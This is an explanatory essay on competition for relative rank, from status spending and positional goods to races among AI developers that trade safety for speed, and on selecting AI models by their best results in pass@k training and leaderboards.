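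Studies of other species provide only limited evidence on rank and risk. Kuziemko and colleagues cite a study of vervet monkeys in which serotonin, a chemical that affects mood and behavior, fell by 40–50% in dominant males that became subordinate and rose by a similar amount in subordinates that became dominant. This suggests that bodily responses to rank are older than human culture, but the monkeys were not choosing between gambles. Hill and Buss point to experiments in which hungry birds preferred variable food sources when a steady one would not meet their needs, but those birds were responding to their own hunger, not to their rivals' success.

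David Cesarini and colleagues estimated in 2009 that genes account for about a fifth of the differences in risk-taking among Swedish twins. Genes could explain why some people take more risks than others without explaining why people gamble more when they are behind. To test whether genes affect this response, researchers would have to measure how much each twin's risk-taking changes with rank, and check whether identical twins are more alike in this response than fraternal twins.

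## The waste in competing for relative standing

A ranking has a fixed number of places, so a player who gambles their way out of last place pushes someone else into it. People who compete for rank can't gain any as a group, yet they still spend money and effort and take risks. This is why the gambling in Ray and Robson's model is wasteful, and ordinary spending on clothes, houses and schooling can be wasteful in the same way.

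### From Veblen to elk antlers

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen argued that people buy expensive things partly to display their wealth, and called this conspicuous consumption. Fred Hirsch introduced the term positional good in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for a good whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. Economic growth can give every family a car, but not a house in the best district. Hirsch compared competition for positional goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

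In 1985 the economist Robert Frank analyzed such spending as an externality, a harm to others that the person choosing does not bear. Someone who builds a larger house makes the neighbors' houses seem smaller but owes them nothing. People therefore spend too much on goods that others compare, and too little on savings, leisure and safety.

Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, gives the example of suits for job interviews. Frank adds prices in an article for LSE. A candidate in a £1,200 suit makes a better impression than rivals in £500 suits. If they all buy £1,200 suits, each has spent £700 more without improving their chance of getting the job.

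Frank's best-known example is the antlers of bull elk. Bulls fight over females, and the one with the larger antlers usually wins, so antlers have grown to about four feet across and 40 pounds. Frank told Evonomics that if every bull could cut its antlers by half, the same bulls would win their fights and all of them would be safer from predators. But no bull gains from being the only one with smaller antlers.

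Slate's *Libertarians With Antlers* (2011) objected that all evolution is positional, since a gazelle's speed also helps it by making it faster than other gazelles. Relative fitness does determine which traits spread, but Frank's point concerns absolute fitness. If all gazelles became slower, predators would probably catch more of them, whereas elk would lose nothing if they all had smaller antlers. The two cases would be alike only if predators caught the same number of gazelles no matter how fast gazelles were overall, because speed would then affect only which ones were caught.

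### How much of a prize the rivals use up

Suppose *n* equal contestants want a prize worth *V* coins, and each one's chance of winning is their own spending divided by the total. Economists call this share-based competition a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. A contestant who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* has an expected gain of

*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

The best *x* is where one more coin of spending adds exactly one coin to the expected prize, or *VY* ÷ (*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If everyone spends the same amount, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and therefore

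*x* = *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

For a prize of 100 coins, this gives:

| Contestants | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Two rivals use up half the prize and ten use up 90% of it, although each spends less as their number grows.

The two rivals would do better if they agreed to spend 12.5 coins each. Both would still win half the time, and each rival's expected gain would rise from 25 coins to 37.5. But either could then break the agreement by spending about 23 coins, which would give that rival a 65% chance of winning and an expected gain of 42 coins. They therefore need some way to enforce the agreement.

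This spending is entirely wasted only if it produces nothing else. A bribe, for example, does not itself use up resources, because the official who takes it can spend the money.

### Status in richer and more equal societies

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) analyzes a society in which status is a person's rank in spending on one visible good. Everyone spends more on it than is efficient. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on the good, and people at any given income are worse off than in a poorer one.

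Suppose, as an extreme case, that the visible good is useful only for gaining status, and that utility is the money a person has left after buying it, multiplied by their status. If incomes are spread evenly between two limits, then in equilibrium each person spends the average income of everyone poorer than they are.

| Range of incomes | Income of the middle person | Spent on the visible good | Left over |
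|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 to 40 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 15 to 25 | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

In the first society, the middle person has a utility of 2.5. Spending one more coin would raise their status from 0.5 to 0.6 but leave them only 4 coins, and their utility would fall to 2.4. Spending one less coin would also reduce it to 2.4.

When everyone receives 10 more coins, as in the second row, they spend all 10 on the visible good, so nobody is happier at a given rank. Someone with 30 coins is much worse off than they would be in the first society, where 30 coins would put them at the top.

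The third society has the same average income as the first but is more equal. Because incomes are closer together, spending one more coin moves a person past more rivals, so everyone competes harder. A person a quarter of the way up the ranking has 17.5 coins instead of 15, but has only 1.25 left after buying the visible good, compared with 2.5 in the first society. *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (2009) likewise found that a person can gain both income and rank and still be worse off.

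Making the rewards for rank more equal has the opposite effect. If status in the first society ran from ¼ to ¾ instead of from 0 to 1, the middle person would spend 7.5 coins instead of 15, and everyone would be better off, including the richest. In *Which Inequality*, Hopkins and Kornienko (2009) found that more equal rewards can benefit most people, while more equal starting wealth can harm the majority. Hopkins later found a similar contrast for gambling.

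These results depend on people caring about rank alone. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins*, shows that if people care about how far behind others they are, greater inequality can increase visible spending and make people at every income worse off. The rank model implies that a change in top incomes alone cannot affect what anyone below spends. But Hopkins cites two studies that found that the spending of the rich affects everyone else's. In support of the rank model, *Leapfrogging over the Joneses* (2020) reports experiments in which people who wanted higher rank spent more on status goods when inequality was lower.

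### Spending that spreads down from the top

Frank thinks spending by top earners affects the middle class through a chain of local comparisons, which he calls an expenditure cascade. When the very rich build larger houses, people just below them want larger ones too, and so on down the income scale. The median new American house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to more than 2,300 in 2000, although by Frank's account the median family's real income had barely changed.

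Families can compete for relative standing without envying anyone. In the United States, houses near better schools cost more, so parents who want a school of average quality have to pay roughly what other parents pay. Some families also buy a heavier car because other people's heavy cars make a light one more dangerous to ride in.

To test the idea, Frank, Bjornulf Ostvik-White and Adam Levine compared 181 American school districts. They measured inequality by dividing the income of a family at the 95th percentile by that of the median family. When this ratio was one unit higher, the median house cost about $38,000 more, against a sample average of just under $125,000. They adjusted for median income, school spending and the number of retired people.

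The result shows that middle-income families pay more in unequal districts, but not that competition for status is the reason. Frank says that conventional models predict no link between inequality and what these families pay, but rich buyers can drive up the price of scarce land even if nobody cares about rank, just as rich neighbors drove up the price of nursery places. Rich families may also choose districts that are attractive in ways the study did not measure.

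### Which goods people judge by comparison

In a study published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked about 250 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one world they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices would be the same in both. About half chose the first world, giving up half their potential income to earn more than others.

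The answers varied from one good to another. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes the 1998 finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) reports mostly similar results in France.

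Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany such questions and let them answer "no preference". On income, the choice was between receiving €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, and receiving €4,000 while others received €6,000.

| Item | Chose to be ahead of others |
|---|---|
| Income | 32.8% |
| Leisure | 25.3% |
| Debt | 16.4% |

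Fewer people chose higher relative income than did at Harvard, even though it would have meant giving up only a quarter of their income instead of half. Part of the difference may be because people could say they had no preference. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead than chose the larger amount.

Nobody gave up any money in these surveys. Some respondents may be reluctant to admit that they want to be ahead of others, and some may not believe that prices would stay the same if everyone else were richer. Behringer and colleagues tested whether the answers reflect comparison with others. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead for every item except debt, but for leisure this link was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other attitudes, such as belief in hard work.

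Frank's argument requires some goods to be more positional than others. If people cared just as much about having more savings and leisure than their neighbors, they would have no reason to give these up to buy a larger house. The surveys support only a modest difference between goods. In Germany, a quarter of people chose to be ahead even in leisure, and the Costa Rican students in *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* cared about relative spending even on insurance.

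### Taxing the competition

Frank's main proposal, in *Luxury Fever* (1999), is a progressive consumption tax. A family would pay tax on its income minus its savings, at a rate that rises with its spending. The 2004 lecture instead proposes a more progressive income tax. Frank compares both to charging factories for their pollution, which lets each factory decide how much to cut.

In the contest with ten rivals, a 100% tax on spending would make contestants pay two coins for every coin they put into the contest. Each would still pay 9 coins in total, but only 4.5 would go into the contest, and everyone's chance of winning would stay at 10%. The government would collect 45 of the 90 coins that the contest would otherwise use up.

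Robson designed a tax for gambles in which people bet partly to gain status. It takes part of a gambler's winnings and refunds part of any losses, so that an extra coin of winnings is worth only what it would be worth if rank stayed fixed. For each extra coin the gambler keeps,

tax = value of the status that the coin brings ÷ value of the coin itself

In the example with a triangular distribution of wealth, a person with 0.75 accepted a fair toss for 0.25. Robson's scheme would take about 0.18 of a win and refund about 0.17 of a loss. This would lower the toss's average utility from 0.90 to 0.82, just below the 0.84 from not betting, so the person would refuse it.

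The scheme tends to tax poorer people's bets and subsidize richer people's. In the example, people with wealth below 2, about two thirds of the population, pay tax on average when they make small fair bets, while people with more wealth receive a subsidy. But to set the rates, a government would have to know how much people value status. It would also have to refund gamblers' losses, which would give people a reason to report losses they never had.

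### Objections to the case for a tax

People may be able to avoid a wasteful contest by choosing a different one. Crooked Timber's *Class, Flatus, Parties* (2006) discusses Will Wilkinson's argument that the ways of gaining status can multiply without limit, so someone with a modest car can be a respected chess player. The spending contest offers some support for this. Ten people competing for one prize of 100 coins spend 90 in total, but if they split into five pairs, each competing for a prize of 20, they spend only 50.

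Clark and Senik found some evidence that people partly choose their comparison groups, since people tend to compare themselves with those they see most often. But changing the comparison may then require changing friends or jobs. Comparing oneself on a different skill, such as chess, also doesn't help a job candidate whose rivals have better suits.

Competition for rank may produce things that other people value. The economist Dwight Lee argues that Frank overlooks creative destruction, Joseph Schumpeter's term for new products and firms replacing old ones. Wealthy people who buy a new device to impress others may help pay for the work that later makes it cheap. In the contest with ten rivals, if each coin spent brought half a coin of benefit to outsiders, the net waste would be 45 coins instead of 90. If each coin brought more than one coin of benefit, a tax would do harm. If people who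 gain status pay those who lose it, as in the market described by Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), the outcome can be efficient without a tax.

It is also unclear what a government should tax. David Friedman, in *Following Arguments Where They Lead*, points out that if schooling is largely positional, as Frank argues, society spends far too much on it. Schooling may also make people more productive, so the right policy depends on the size of each effect. Robin Hanson complained on Overcoming Bias that Frank had not shown that the activities he wanted to tax caused more waste than those he wanted to subsidize. The surveys don't settle this, because they measure how much people care about being ahead, not how much they spend on it or what else the spending produces.

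Some critics object that a government should not tax people because others envy them. Frank accepts that society should discourage envy, and that people who are merely upset by others' spending may be the ones who should adapt. His case for a tax rests mainly on practical costs, such as having to buy a more expensive house to get a child into an average school. He also argues that top earners would lose little if they all had slightly smaller houses.

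People can be unhappy about others' good fortune without any resources being wasted. In *A Pure Hedonic Theory of Utility and Status*, Courty and Engineer consider people who compare how happy they are instead of what they own. Such comparisons can greatly reduce average happiness, but unless they are very intense, they do not change what people buy or which outcomes are efficient. So if the comparisons are not that intense and the market outcome would be efficient without them, no tax could make some people better off without making others worse off.

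## Competition among AI developers

A spending contest mainly wastes the contestants' own resources, but competition among companies building advanced AI could harm everyone if one of them skimps on safety to finish first. For example, its system might help criminals attack computer networks or act in ways its makers can't control.

### Private gambles and shared danger

A developer that spends its budget on an untested way of training AI makes its own results more variable. If the method fails, the developer falls behind and its rivals benefit. Most of the gambles in the earlier models are of this kind. A developer that skips safety tests to release a product a month sooner also endangers its rivals and the public. Like a drought, this danger affects everyone at once, but it comes from the competitors' own choices.

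Evidence about private gambles can't show whether competition makes developers careless about shared danger. A weightlifter who attempts too heavy a weight loses only a place in the ranking, but a developer that causes a disaster may suffer along with everyone else, which gives it a reason for restraint that the weightlifter lacks.

Suppose two developers are equally likely to win a race if both take care. Cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning against a careful rival from 1/2 to 3/4, but brings a 20% chance of disaster if it wins. If both cut safety, each again wins half the time. To each developer, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth *v*, and a disaster is worth 0. A developer's average payoff is then:

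| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 0.5 + 0.5*v* | 0.25 + 0.6*v* |
| Developer cuts safety | 0.6 + 0.25*v* | 0.4 + 0.4*v* |

A developer gains by cutting safety if *v* is below 0.4 when its rival is careful, or below 0.75 when its rival also cuts safety. The incentive is stronger in the second case because a careful developer with a careless rival already faces a 15% chance of disaster. Cutting safety too raises that chance only to 20% and doubles the developer's own chance of winning.

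If *v* is between 0.4 and 0.75, it is stable for both developers to take care and also for both to cut corners, because neither gains by changing alone. When *v* is 0.5, for example, each averages 0.75 if both take care and 0.6 if both cut corners. To take care, each developer in this range needs to be confident that the other will too. If *v* is below 0.4, both would still be better off if both took care, but each would break an agreement to do so unless someone enforced it.

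A developer can take risks without liking them, because its choice depends on how bad losing seems compared with disaster. When *v* is 0.75, a losing developer would lose three times as much from a disaster as it would have gained by winning. If disaster seems worse than that, a developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar payoffs for two countries and argues that self-interest could lead them toward a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

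### Racing to the precipice

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's success. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the team, so *e* is 1 − *v* in the two-developer example.

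Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth *se* more than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins become more dangerous, at a cost of ε/*n*. The two effects balance when

*s* = μ ÷ (*en*)

Teams take full care if this comes to 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and rises when capability matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

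| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team has to lower its own safety enough to deter the runner-up from undercutting it. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The strongest team still comes first, as it would have if every team had taken full care.

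Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then rarely one of the weak teams that take risks. With μ at 10 and enmity at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 0.75% to 0.04%. In Dekel and Scotchmer's contests, a larger number of competitors instead changed which private gamble would spread.

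### When developers can respond to each other

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits.

For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they advance only as fast as safety research, a pace that avoids all danger. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, two equal firms do better by both holding back. A firm that starts racing alone gains little, because its rival notices and races too. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between.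 The two-developer example has the same three ranges.

Secrecy is harmful in this model. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, one firm can build a lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. This reverses the 2013 result because firms can now use information to detect a rival that has stopped cooperating. The newer assumption is more realistic because AI companies revise their plans many times, although they can still hide much of their work.

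*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why competing labs go too fast. In its scenario, each of three labs counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the group, and each hopes to take the commercial prize from the others. The scenario starts with AI that can automate the programming of AI and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

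| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race, prize half as sensitive to speed | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

In the first row's race, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. So a fairly gradual reward for being early, far from winner-take-all, can be enough to produce a dangerous race.

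These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the prize's sensitivity to speed so that labs race as fast as the scenario assumes. The share of the added risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize first closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it second closes only about 39%.

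In the same model, publishing can slow a race. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger. They would then choose the same pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

Safety requirements help less than one might expect if they don't limit speed. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, requiring each lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% leads the labs to put a larger share of the remaining computing power into research. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%.

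Experiments have not yet tested shared danger as directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more in that round, but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent chose it, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

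These patterns came from exploratory analyses, and the effect of being behind was not significant in every version. The experiment adds to the evidence that people take private gambles when they are behind. Because the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, the experiment leaves open whether people who are behind would also endanger their rivals.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

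Some AI companies' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

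In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a dangerous level of capability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. According to Semafor, an executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations.

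OpenAI's clause allows the company to be less cautious if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's appendix requires Anthropic to be more cautious if its rivals are careful. Both fit the middle range of the two-developer example, where each developer does best by doing what its rival does. In that range, conditional promises can help all the companies be careful, but they can also leave each one waiting for the others to be careful first.

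Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The race models support only part of this argument. In the two-developer example, one careful developer lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint also reduces the danger, though by much less than a common rule would. A lone pause would make things worse only if falling behind stopped the careful company from doing something valuable, such as safety research on the newest AI systems. Neither model includes this effect.

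The research organization GovAI makes a different case for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it won't keep. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development.

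### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

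The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. Amodei and the forecasters may both be right, since a product that arrives six weeks late can lose customers even if the research behind it has hardly slowed.

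Anthropic also promised not to use each new leading model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's models, so they are not independent.

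The delay shows that a leading developer will slow down somewhat without a binding agreement. But it is weak evidence against the race models, because its estimated effect on capabilities is small and the models predict only that a developer acting alone will not slow down much.

Anthropic's position in the race may also influence what it wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slower race is the one winning it. A speed limit on all developers could protect a lead, much as a contestant who is ahead benefits when luck matters less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the leader pauses while the follower catches up, so the leader loses its advantage. The call for a slowdown is consistent with either self-interest or real concern about danger.

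### Whether the winner takes all

The AI market does not currently look winner-take-all. Several companies sell competing models, and customers can switch between them or use more than one. According to Karpf, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI and made a profit for two quarters in a row, so being first did not guarantee a lasting lead. Amodei estimates that US companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Some developers also release open models, which anyone can download and run. This limits how much the leaders can charge for abilities those models already have.

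Under these conditions, rewards decline gradually with rank. A developer in third place still has customers to lose, so a private gamble that risks the whole company is less attractive than in Dekel and Scotchmer's contests. A leader might copy a rival's new method to protect its position, as a leading yacht copies the turns of the boat behind it.

The industry's enormous spending on chips and data centers is poor evidence of a winner-take-all market. Rivals can together spend nearly as much as a prize is worth even when each one's chance of winning is only its share of total spending. Companies may also invest heavily because they expect a very large market. According to Karpf, Anthropic has told investors about potential sales of $30 trillion. A company that expected only a hundredth of that would still be investing for $300 billion in sales.

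The rewards may become more concentrated if AI takes over AI research. In Gan's racing scenario, progress speeds up so much that the first half of the capability range takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished. Today's market shares are a poor guide to competition under such conditions. Developers also act on what they expect, so a race can be intense even if they are wrong to believe that the winner will take everything.

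### How much selection there has been

The models of inherited gambles apply only where there are many contests and winning choices can spread. There are only a few leading AI developers, and luck could decide which of them survive. Developers also choose their strategies and can change them while staying in business. Anthropic, for example, issued nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The claim that selection favors reckless developers is therefore an inference rather than an observation, as careful ones have had little time to fail and be replaced. The race models don't depend on selection, because they assume that developers weigh their options and respond to rivals.

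Investors, employees and customers could still act somewhat like selection by moving toward successful companies, and they may reward care as well as speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "race to the top." When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

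If careful developers attract better staff in the two-developer example, cutting safety might raise the chance of winning against a careful rival to only 60% instead of 75%. Cutting safety would then never benefit a developer, whether or not its rival takes care. Amodei heads a company that benefits from a reputation for safety, and his account does not measure the size of the effect. Records of where job candidates and customers went after a developer tightened or loosened its safety policy would provide a better test.

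## Selecting AI systems by their best results

Few leading AI companies have failed so far, but selection happens constantly inside them. Developers produce many versions of a program, a model or an answer, score them and keep the highest-scoring ones.

The most literal case is evolutionary search, in which software makes many altered copies of a piece of code, tests them, keeps only the top scorers and makes the next round of copies from those. Some training methods reward a model for the best of several attempts at a problem. Leaderboards bring publicity to the highest-ranked model, and contests among AI agents offer prizes to the winners.

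### How a worse system can come first

Suppose system A scores 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2, while system B scores 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and both follow bell curves. If each runs once, B beats A 67% of the time. The comparison changes if only the best of several tries counts:

| Tries | Expected best score of A | Expected best score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
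| 3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

A is more likely than B to exceed any score above 2, so it tail-dominates B. An evolutionary search that starts with equal numbers of each and tests every copy once will therefore favor A if its selection is strict enough. A makes up 37% of the top half, 58% of the top tenth and 96% of the top hundredth.

Selecting by the best result is useful if the developer wants a single good answer. Someone looking for a faster algorithm can run A 100 times, check the results and keep the best one, because the algorithm will work just as well later. It is a mistake if the developer wants a good system and the high score was luck. Suppose a developer tests 50 copies of A and 50 of B once each and releases the top scorer. That copy is an A about 90% of the time, so the released system averages only about 0.1 in later use, compared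 with 0.5 for a copy picked at random. If the developer instead tests each copy 25 times and compares the averages, a B almost always comes first.

### Training for the best of several attempts

AI companies often train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Although attempts are scored relative to each other, subtracting the average doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward, so this comparison doesn't favor risk-taking.

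The incentive changes if the reward depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose method 1 solves 60% of problems and method 2 solves the other 40%, but the model can't tell which kind of problem it has. With one attempt, it should always use method 1. With two, it should choose at random for each attempt, using method 1 60% of the time. This raises the share of problems solved within two attempts from 60% to 76%, but lowers success on a single attempt from 60% to 52%. The best policy is a mixture, as it was for the type in Heller and Nehama's example that split its members between a safe and a risky option.

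Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, worked out how to credit individual attempts under this objective. In the basic version of their method, a wrong answer also earns credit, in proportion to the chance that a random group of *k* attempts containing it would include a right one. With 16 attempts and *k* set to 8, a right answer earns 0.5. A wrong answer earns 0.23 if only one of the 16 attempts is right, and 0.47 if four are. The gap between right and wrong answers is larger when right answers are rare, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. Failed attempts earn credit from the success of others in their group, whereas the losers in Dekel and Scotchmer's contests left no offspring.

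A toy example from the same paper shows how a larger *k* can favor risk. An attempt produces a number *x* and scores *x*² if *x* is between 0 and 1, but 0 if *x* is above 1. The model chooses a target, and its attempts scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best target is about 0.86 for a single attempt, with 8% of attempts overshooting 1, and about 0.97 for the best of eight, with nearly 40% overshooting. Moving from the lower target to the higher one reduces the average attempt's score from 0.66 to 0.51 but raises the average best-of-eight score from 0.91 to 0.94.

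Walder and Karkhanis also trained real models, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one try and in 16 tries. The puzzles come from an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning.

| Model and task | Trained for one try: 1 / 16 tries | Trained for the best of eight: 1 / 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
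| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama, coding | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
| Gemma, puzzles | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 |
| Llama, puzzles | 3.3 / 8.0 | 29.7 / 43.1 |

In mathematics and coding, the models scored a few points lower on a single try but gained more over 16 tries, much as one would expect from replacing B with A. On the puzzles, they improved at both, probably because they explored more. When training rewarded single tries, Gemma found at least one solution to only 12% of its training puzzles, so it had few successes to learn from. Rewarding the best of eight tries raised that share to 84%.

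A model can also explore first and become more reliable later. Walder and Karkhanis rewarded a model for the best of eight attempts for 1,500 steps, then switched to rewarding single attempts. The final model did better than one trained only on single attempts when both were given several attempts, and no worse when they were given one.

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance similarly argue that rewarding single attempts makes models too conservative, because a promising approach that ends in a wrong answer receives no reward. In their experiments, rewarding the best of several attempts improved performance over several attempts without reducing it on a single attempt. After further training, a 7-billion-parameter model outscored much larger models of the time, including GPT-4o, on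 logic puzzles.

### Publishing the best of several versions

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions there and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

A company that does this benefits from luck as well as from real differences between its versions. To measure the luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

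LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the better score. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score about 6 points above its true level on average.

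The two sides disagree more about how much a company can gain from testing many versions. Singh and colleagues found a large gain in simulations, but their paper reports it inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 scores drawn from a bell curve is about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so LMArena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies about 27.

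The smaller figure makes sense if the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, while the larger one requires real differences in how much users like them. LMArena points out that the effect of luck fades as new users vote on the released model, and that a leaderboard is partly meant to help companies find their best version. But Singh and colleagues also found signs that models can improve on the Arena's kind of question without improving much elsewhere. The version that wins may therefore suit the Arena's voters best without being the most useful for other work.

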